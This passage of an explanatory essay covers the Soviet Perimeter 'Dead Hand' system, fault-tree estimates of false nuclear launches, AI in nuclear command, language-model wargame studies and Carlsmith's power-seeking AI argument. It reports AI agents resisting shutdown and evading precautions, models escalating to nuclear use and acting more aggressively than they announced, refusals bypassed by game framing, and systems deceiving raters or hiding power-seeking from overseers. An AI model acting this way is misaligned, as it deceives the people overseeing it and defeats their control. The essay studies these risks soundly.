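Leaders could give the preliminary command before deciding to fight. Podvig notes that it is not a launch order, so the threshold for giving it is not especially high. Leaders could also use the command rockets directly if they detected an attack too late for the normal procedure. Kataev described this option in another interview, which the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarizes.

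The Soviet Union tested part of this sequence on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, later worked out what had happened by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent an activation message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that normally keep lower ranks from launching missiles. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket flew within radio range of missile bases in Kazakhstan. It relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

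The test is good evidence that an order could travel from the radio station to a distant silo without help from local crews. It is weak evidence about what would have prompted the order, because no bombs had exploded, the General Staff was alive, and Blair does not say whether a crew at the station had to approve the launch.

### How automatic it was

Blair believed that Perimeter was nearly all automatic, although a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". He made the claim in the *New York Times*, and other specialists the newspaper consulted thought it unlikely but by no means impossible, according to *The Independent*.

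Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, described a larger role for the crew. He told Thompson that if there were explosions and all communications were broken, the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word. He also said that the Soviets had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected them all.

David Hoffman, author of the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, gives a similar account. In an interview published by Daily Kos (2009), he described three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. They had a checklist of three questions: whether the switch was on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Soviet planners had considered doing without the officers but decided it was too risky. In an obituary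 of Yarynich for West Hawaii Today (2012), Hoffman called the system "partially automatic". His account is not fully independent of the others, because he wrote in the same obituary that the colonel had also shared key details with Blair.

Two of the Soviet officials interviewed by Hines and colleagues contradict each other about whether a fully automatic system was ever put in place. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that it was. He said that leaders would switch it on only in a crisis, and that light, radioactivity and air pressure would then trigger it without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his staff had designed this sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Surikov said that Korobushin then persuaded Marshal Sergei Akhromeev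 to reject it, and that it "was never realized".

An internal paper from 1985 supports Surikov. In it Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. The paper appears in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Perimeter went on duty in 1985 by Hoffman's account and in 1986 by the Russian defence ministry's. Belyakov probably would not have asked for a fully automated system if Perimeter had been one.

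In the original plan, leaders could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel it after a false alarm. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, planners rejected the idea because the process might have been impossible to stop once it began. Podvig concludes that the system has never operated in an automatic mode, but says it is unknown how much freedom the crew would have.

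The version the Soviets seem to have adopted launches missiles only if a crew orders it, whereas the rejected version would have launched them at the end of a countdown unless someone stopped it. Hesitation would therefore have led to a launch only in the rejected version.

The dispute is partly about what "automatic" means. Local crews have no role once the command rockets are in the air, so a missile officer in Kazakhstan could fairly call the launch automatic even if a colonel near Moscow had decided to launch.

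### What the bunker crew could know

Barrett pointed out in a 2016 RAND Corporation paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, that the crew would have to choose knowing little beyond what the system displayed. It would show that sensors had detected a nuclear explosion and that the links to headquarters were dead. Officers who doubt an ordinary missile warning can check a second kind of sensor or telephone their superiors. The bunker crew could not call its superiors, because it gets its authority only after losing contact with them.

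Nobody knows who would be on duty either. Thompson says it might be a minister sent in during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy. When he suggested to Yarynich that soldiers learn to follow checklists, and that one who believed the enemy had just destroyed his country would surely launch, Yarynich said he could not tell what he himself would do. No crew has ever faced the choice, so the formula in the 2013 false-alarm model would again give a one-half chance of launch.

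Even a crew that believed every reading would have a reason to refuse to launch, because the attack would already have happened and launching would save nobody at home.

### Doomsday machines and commitment

Any state that threatens to retaliate wants its enemy to believe that it will strike back if attacked. But after an attack, striking back would kill millions of people and restore nothing, so the enemy may doubt that the survivors would do it. A commitment device addresses this doubt by taking the choice away from the survivors.

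Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme version of this idea in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a state spending $10 billion on a device that would destroy all human life. The state would protect the device, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. Coding errors aside, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would certainly kill himself and his own population.

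Kahn also described a more ambitious machine that would blow up the world if the Soviets broke any rule in a code written by the Americans. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and he thought the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having such a machine.

Kahn was arguing against doomsday machines. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped to found, lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine is not controllable, because if deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people too automatically, and nobody could intervene. Kahn thought that most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy such a machine.

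Perimeter is closer to what Kahn called the Homicide Pact Machine, which would ensure that an attack automatically led to both sides being destroyed, but would not be built to kill everyone else. Even so, Soviet planners rejected the automatic version for much the same reason that Kahn gave.

A commitment device can deter only an enemy who knows about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker values a successful first strike at 1 and counts retaliation as a loss of 20. Attacking looks worthwhile if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the attacker believes the chance is 2 per cent, a secret machine that raises the true chance to 90 per cent will not prevent the attack.

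The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. The Soviet military did not tell even the lead Soviet arms negotiator. Belyakov had understood the problem with secrecy in 1985 and wanted an automated system that the adversary would be told about. Yarynich later told Hoffman that the secrecy was utter stupidity.

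### Restraining the Soviet leadership

Thompson gives two reasons for the silence. The Soviets feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it mainly to influence their own leaders. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning and expects to be dead within minutes has a strong motive to launch at once. With Perimeter switched on he can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. Waiting also makes an attack easier to confirm, since explosions at home are far easier to verify than missile launches on another continent. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

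The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without Perimeter, and the witnesses disagree about that too. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their systems to survive an attack. Korobushin told Hines that nobody on his side was capable of starting a first strike, and that the forces were preparing to launch while American missiles were still in flight. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union relied on retaliating after an attack had begun, and so was under little pressure to use its missiles before it lost them. Perimeter would have restrained Soviet leaders a great deal if Surikov was right, but only a little if Podvig is.

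The claim also comes from former Soviet officials, one of whom helped build the system and was proud of it. Thompson gives no example of a crisis in which leaders switched Perimeter on and waited.

### A fault tree for a false Perimeter launch

Barrett also examined how Perimeter could start a war by mistake, a possibility that the 2013 model had left out. In his fault tree, a false launch requires all of the following:

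- Russia has a working Perimeter system.
- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war, and activate it.
- The system registers false signs of an American nuclear attack.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

For the third condition to hold, the sensors must detect an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow at about the same time as the command links fail. The explosion could be a meteorite or a terrorist's nuclear bomb. The links could fail because of a cyberattack, other criminal activity or a technical accident. As a formula, the tree amounts to

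λ(false launch) = P(working) × P(activated) × [λ(meteorite) × P(mistaken for attack) + λ(terrorist bomb) × P(mistaken for attack)] × P(links fail) × P(operator launches)

where λ is again a yearly rate and each P is the probability of a step, given the ones before it. The two probabilities of a mistake need not be equal. Barrett puts no numbers on any of the branches.

The figures he cites are enough to calculate a rough upper limit on how often a meteorite could cause a launch. About eight asteroids a year explode over the Earth with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. The area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is about one part in 16,000 of the Earth's surface, so an explosion of this size should happen there about once in 2,000 years. If leaders activate Perimeter only in crises, and a three-week crisis comes once in 50 years, the explosion and the crisis will coincide less than once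 in a million years. For a launch to follow, the links would also have to fail and the operator would have to decide to launch. The sensors measure radioactivity as well as light and pressure, and a meteorite produces no radioactivity.

Leaving the system on in calm periods would remove most of this protection, because an asteroid explosion would no longer have to coincide with a crisis. Sensors can mistake an asteroid for a bomb. In October 1990, American satellites flagged an explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to determine what it was.

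A terrorist bomb is a more serious danger because one event could satisfy several conditions at once. The sensors would correctly detect an explosion, and the blast might also cut the communication links. In Barrett's scenario, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington during a crisis between Russia and the United States, and two minutes later a nuclear attack hits the Moscow region. An official in the Perimeter bunker feels the second blast and loses contact with headquarters. He has an hour in which he can launch, and he does not know about the explosion near Washington, which is the best clue that the United States did not attack. Terrorists could also wait for a crisis, so the fact that Russia is rarely in one offers less protection against them than against meteorites.

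An attack by another country, such as China, could be even worse. It would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications, and Perimeter registers that combination as evidence of an American strike. Barrett hopes the operators would bear this possibility in mind.

He also argues that Perimeter might reduce the overall risk of war. Leaders who trust it feel less pressure to launch on warning, so they are less likely to react to an ordinary false alarm. The 2013 model's average for mistaken launches in crises is about 0.01 a year for the two countries together. If half of that comes from Russia, and Perimeter made Russian leaders half as likely to launch on a false alarm, the risk would fall by roughly 0.0025 a year, which is thousands of times the upper limit for the meteorite path.

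But the figure of 0.01 depends on the same one-half chance of launch, and there is no estimate of the probability of the terrorist path to weigh against the benefit. The benefit also disappears if leaders activate Perimeter and then launch on warning anyway. On balance, Perimeter with a crew looks less dangerous than a habit of launching on warning, but more dangerous than waiting out an alarm without Perimeter.

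### American predelegation

The United States also feared losing its leaders, and dealt with this mainly by giving more people authority to launch. Blair writes that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in force. He added that both countries' militaries held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, contrary to the common belief that they had to get them from their presidents.

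From 1961 to 1990 the United States also kept a command aircraft, Looking Glass, in the air around the clock. Its crew could give the launch order if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. The Americans told the Soviets about it, so unlike Perimeter, it could serve as a deterrent. According to Thompson, the United States had its own command rockets and sensors for nuclear explosions, but it feared accidents and so never joined them into a single system. Soviet officers had suspicions about American automation, and Korobushin told Hines that American flying command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands.

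The conditions for a launch were thus nearly the same in both countries, but American officers judged whether they had been met, while in the Soviet system equipment checked them and the crew made only the final decision whether to launch. Predelegation gives many officers the chance to make a mistake or act without orders, possibly at all times and not only in a crisis. But an officer who has to work out whether a war has begun may notice evidence that no sensor would register.

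### Perimeter since the Cold War

In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin, who reports the interview, says that the system's capabilities are unknown and that most of what people say about it is rumour. Ryabikhin also reports an unconfirmed claim that its central component uses AI software. In 2009 Thompson said that the system was still in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

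In February 2025 Podvig judged that Russia's basic command procedures had probably not changed since Soviet times, although some details may have. Russia's declared policy now puts more emphasis on launching on warning. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have added these words partly to make attackers less certain of its response. If Russian leaders mean them literally, Perimeter is doing little to keep them from launching on warning.

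In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, brought up the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump. The next day Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Medvedev's remark brought the system some publicity, which it had lacked in the 1980s, but did not reveal anything about its condition.

### Comparing Perimeter with an AI agent

An AI agent that acts on its own goals may differ from Perimeter in every respect below.

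| | Perimeter | AI agent acting on its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Leaders chose retaliation | Training may produce a goal that nobody chose |
| Trigger | Designers specified explosions and broken links | The agent may choose when to act |
| Targets | Planners chose them in advance | The agent may choose them as it goes |
| Changes of plan | The system cannot make any | The agent may adapt to what it learns |
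| Shutdown | The system cannot resist it | The agent may try to prevent it |

Barrett could draw his tree because the trigger is fixed. A false launch requires a communications failure and something that looks like a nuclear explosion, so an analyst can list the events that might produce both. Nobody can make a similar list for an agent that chooses when and how to act.

The version of Perimeter that came closest to loss of control was one that planners rejected because they feared they could not stop it. That system might have kept running if a stop order failed to arrive, but it would not have blocked the order. Engineers could reduce this danger with extra communication links, and the Soviets apparently avoided it by leaving the decision to a crew. An AI agent with a reason to keep running might look for ways around both precautions.

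## AI systems in nuclear warning and launch decisions

A government could put an AI system into its nuclear chain of command and still set the system's goals. The system would have more freedom than Perimeter, whose designers fixed every trigger in advance. It could interpret sensor data, recommend a response, or order a launch. Each of these jobs replaces or shapes a different human judgement and so affects a different part of a risk estimate.

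Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect command systems against cyberattack. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that even this integration is moving faster than the safeguards.

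### Interpreting sensor data

Early-warning systems already use partly automated tools to detect and track possible launches. AI could also change how officers receive and check the data, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Officers must judge whether a signal means a real attack, as Petrov had to in 1983.

Software could help intelligence analysts who have more material than they can examine. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, describes a 1962 intelligence failure. The United States had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a nuclear storage site in northern Russia, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the two sets of photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade an island that probably held nuclear warheads.

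AI could also save time during an alarm. In the false-alarm model of Barrett and his co-authors, officers take three and a half minutes on average to explain a signal, and they fail to explain 24 per cent of signals within five minutes. If software halved the average time, they would fail to explain only 6 per cent.

NORAD's procedure relies on a second kind of sensor to catch the errors of the first. If one AI system interprets the data from both, it might make the same mistake twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software mistakes a harmless event for an attack in 1 in 100 satellite readings and 1 in 100 radar readings. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong once in 10,000 events. If one AI system interprets both, and a tenth of its mistakes carry over from one to the other, both are wrong about once in 1,000 events, so officers would see a false alarm confirmed about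 ten times as often.

O'Brien points out that a rival has every reason to flood sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and that fighting may then destroy the sensors and the links between them. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts that AI could reduce human error in a crisis, but fears that its flaws could raise the risk "subtly and without warning".

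### Recommending a response

An adviser influences which options a leader considers and how threatening the situation looks. A US president with a few minutes to decide has little chance to change the prepared plans, for example by sparing certain targets. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an AI tool might let the president ask for new options and see estimates of their military effects and civilian deaths.

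AI could take over much of the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that people may keep the final authority to launch while machines assess the enemy's intentions and narrow down the possible responses. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, overload them with information and speed up escalation.

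The danger of using AI in nuclear launch decisions would depend partly on what the systems recommend. Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by giving them simulated crises to manage.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and co-authors had language models run fictional countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

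*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes 21 games between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The two sides were fictional superpowers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

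The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Any action at the nuclear level, even a threat, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the scale. The other side could not tell that it was an accident. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

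In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which starts with a strike on a military target. That figure probably overstates actual use somewhat, because it appears to include threats against cities, which rank higher on the scale than a tactical strike. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its games.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
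|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases. In one, Gemini chose all-out war. In the other two, Payne mainly says that GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions and accidents raised them to the maximum, but in some footnotes he describes the maximum actions as GPT-5.2's choices.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 of them for which he could observe the response. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of these, and after 18 per cent of those at the level of tactical use or above. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

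GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. It won three-quarters of its games with a deadline, but lost every game against another model when there was none. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes one turn before the deadline.

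### What a game without real stakes can show

Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The score depended on territory, so a model lost no points for killing civilians. In one scenario, Payne told the players that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that used nuclear weapons there may have been following its instructions. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show that the models were more reckless than human players would have been. In an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

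Presenting a launch decision as a game also changes models' answers. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an invented contest over a resource called "oranium" in which only one country has nuclear weapons. Several of the nine models tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's moves in a game are therefore weak evidence of what it would say in a real emergency. Its refusals in testing offer little reassurance either, because military planners also present their questions as exercises.

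Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios, varied which nuclear-armed state was deciding, and asked eight models each question five times. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

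The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In each of Payne's games, the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The number of opportunities accounts for much of the gap between the studies, and the rules, deadlines and different models could account for the rest. An adviser that a government consults hundreds of times in a crisis needs a far lower error rate than one it consults once.

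Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Real differences in doctrine may partly explain the gap between countries, but not the disagreement between identical runs.

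Simulations like these can show that a behaviour is possible and that a change of context can bring it out, but not how often it would occur in a real crisis. The change in GPT-5.2 is therefore the most useful of Payne's results, because anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have judged it cautious. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

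### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that AI do more than advise. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles might go undetected for most of their flight.

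Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles that move by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own missiles close enough to its rivals to frighten them into negotiating. The two found drawbacks in all three and suggested a fourth option, an AI system that would detect an attack, select a fitting response from those the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They were tentative about this, acknowledging that AI fails in many ways, and said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whatever the remedy.

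They noted that their system would differ from Perimeter because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the threat. It would also have to act sooner. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, but a system meant to respond within a missile's six-minute flight has to act on sensor evidence, so it would combine launch on warning with automated retaliation. Nobody could refuse to launch on a false alarm. If both the United States and Russia had such systems, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 20, the fault tree's figure for leaders who always launch.

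O'Brien replied a month later that the new weapons had not changed the balance much. Over long distances, he wrote, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives a president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could not reach Offutt Air Force Base, which is far inland in Nebraska, and submarines with cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades. Lowther and McGiffin had also mentioned a program that mastered Go, a board game in which players can always see every piece. O'Brien doubted that a computer could cope with the missing and false data of a real war.

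O'Brien's argument is stronger, mainly because the United States always has missile submarines at sea. An attacker cannot expect to destroy them, so a president does not need to reply within six minutes. The attack could still kill the president, but O'Brien lists cheaper precautions, including mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if their government is gone.

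A government might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment in which British members of parliament and the public read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the decision to carry it out. People answering a survey risk nothing, and a real government would have to be convinced that the automation existed. Still, the result gives an aggressive leader a motive for automating the decision.

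### Official commitments to human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand control to AI, Free Malaysia Today reported in *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

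By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea, and North Korea has threatened automatic retaliation. The commitments differ in what they cover.

| State | Date | What people are to control |
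|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | People are to play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
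| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

Pakistan has also endorsed the principle. Read literally, the joint American and Chinese statement would allow AI to interpret every sensor and write every option, as long as a person made the final choice. Defenders of an automated system might even argue that the president had made that choice by approving its responses in advance. The 2026 American wording is harder to evade because it requires a person "in the loop" in all cases, both when informing the president and when carrying out the order.

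Under the definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on these terms. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes using that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states had no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

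Limits on AI would also be hard to verify, as Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would need access to a rival's most secret computers to learn how its leaders receive advice. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* was still calling for agreements to turn the political principle into working safeguards.

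### Authority without judgement

Leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. It is the greatest power they hold, and a machine's mistake could kill them and destroy their country. Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic system even though they feared losing their leadership in a first strike. Governments probably gave up little by making the public commitments, since most of them want to keep control anyway. Most nuclear-armed states therefore seem unlikely to formally hand the decision to a machine, at least in peacetime.

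But if AI checks the warning information, leaders who still make the launch decision will have little basis for doubting an alarm. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, having a human "in the loop" has historically meant that a person checks and analyses the warning information, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. In his 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*, James Johnson argues, in Payne's summary, that shorter decision times and machine reasoning that people cannot follow could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

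A very accurate system could make the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system judges 100,000 suspicious signals, of which one is a real attack, and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. It would report about 100 false attacks along with the real one, so each warning would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being true. A president who had six minutes to decide and knew only that the system was 99.9 per cent accurate might well conclude that the warning was almost certainly true.

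No leader is known to have faced a nuclear alarm from an AI system, so how strongly such an alarm would influence a leader's decision is a guess. People do sometimes overrule computers, as NORAD officers did in 1979, but those officers could compare the faulty display with independent radars and satellites. Officers who see only an AI system's combined assessment cannot make that comparison. The risk that humans will keep control in name only is more pressing than the risk of a formal handover to AI, because it could happen without any government breaking its promise to keep humans in control. Governments could reduce the danger by giving officers separate access to the raw data and by building forces that do not have to launch within minutes.

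### Between a weapon and an agent

As with a weapon, people choose the purpose of an AI system in nuclear command, decide what to connect it to and can remove it. It also acts within a procedure they designed. An analyst can therefore keep much of the fault tree, replacing the officers' error rates with the software's and adding the chance that several checks fail together.

A language model resembles an agent in that its developers train its behaviour rather than write out each response. They cannot list in advance what it will recommend in an unfamiliar crisis, and they may misjudge it from its past conduct. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. When it took an action in the middle of the scale, around the nuclear threshold, the action was more aggressive than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Error rates for the fault tree would have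 to come mostly from peacetime tests and exercises, and they could be badly wrong in a real crisis if the system behaves differently under pressure.

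## How an AI system could cause a catastrophe that nobody ordered

When a government puts AI into its nuclear command system, officials decide what the AI is for. An AI agent might also cause a catastrophe in pursuit of a goal that no government, company or user gave it. People who fear this usually have four steps in mind:

1. Training leaves a system with a goal that its developers did not intend.
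2. People put the system to work and give it access to tools, money and other computers.
3. The system makes plans that include gaining power and staying switched on, because both help it reach the goal.
4. When people try to correct it or shut it down, it acts to stop them.

In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described two ways the first step could happen. In one, developers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes with it, such as a human rater's approval. An answer rated ten out of ten is probably good. But a more capable system trained to earn tens might learn to deceive the rater, and high marks would then no longer indicate good answers.

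The other problem is that training selects systems that perform well without determining what they aim for. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, but people want food, sex and status, and many use contraception. He also distinguishes having the wrong aim from lacking skill. An employee who gives a bad presentation is incompetent, while one who cleverly steals from the company is competent but misaligned.

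The third step depends on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach some other goal. Someone who wants to sail round the world, for example, first has to get a boat. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how this applies to machines: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds more generally that certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and protecting one's goals from change, are useful for almost any final goal.

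If developers penalize a system whenever they catch it seeking power, it might learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely, because gaining power often produces the results they reward.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith had already assigned probabilities to the six premises of an argument of this kind, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans.

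| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Specialized tools that make no plans may do most of the work |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers may train out visible power-seeking, and tests may reveal many remaining problems |
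| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt a response first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Even a trillion dollars of damage is far from a total loss of power |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

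For scale, he put the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion. Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or a 5 per cent chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070. By the time of his March 2022 talk, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, having become more worried about the second to fifth premises in particular. A note he added to the report that May gives the same figure.

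He warned readers not to rely on the number. The result ranged from 0.1 per cent with low values for the premises to 40 per cent with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Some people who commented on his report put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70 or 80 per cent, while others thought it was very low.

Splitting an argument into many premises can also lower the resulting probability, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he had adjusted the numbers to be consistent, so this is not an independent check. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps the other numbers would get about 10 per cent.

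None of the six premises corresponds to a launch order. People affect the outcome through their incentives to build such systems, their decisions to deploy them and their responses to accidents. The probability estimates also have less evidence behind them than the fault tree for false alarms, which used real counts of sensor alarms. Nobody can count how often a system of the kind Carlsmith describes has escaped human control.

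### Passive and active dangers

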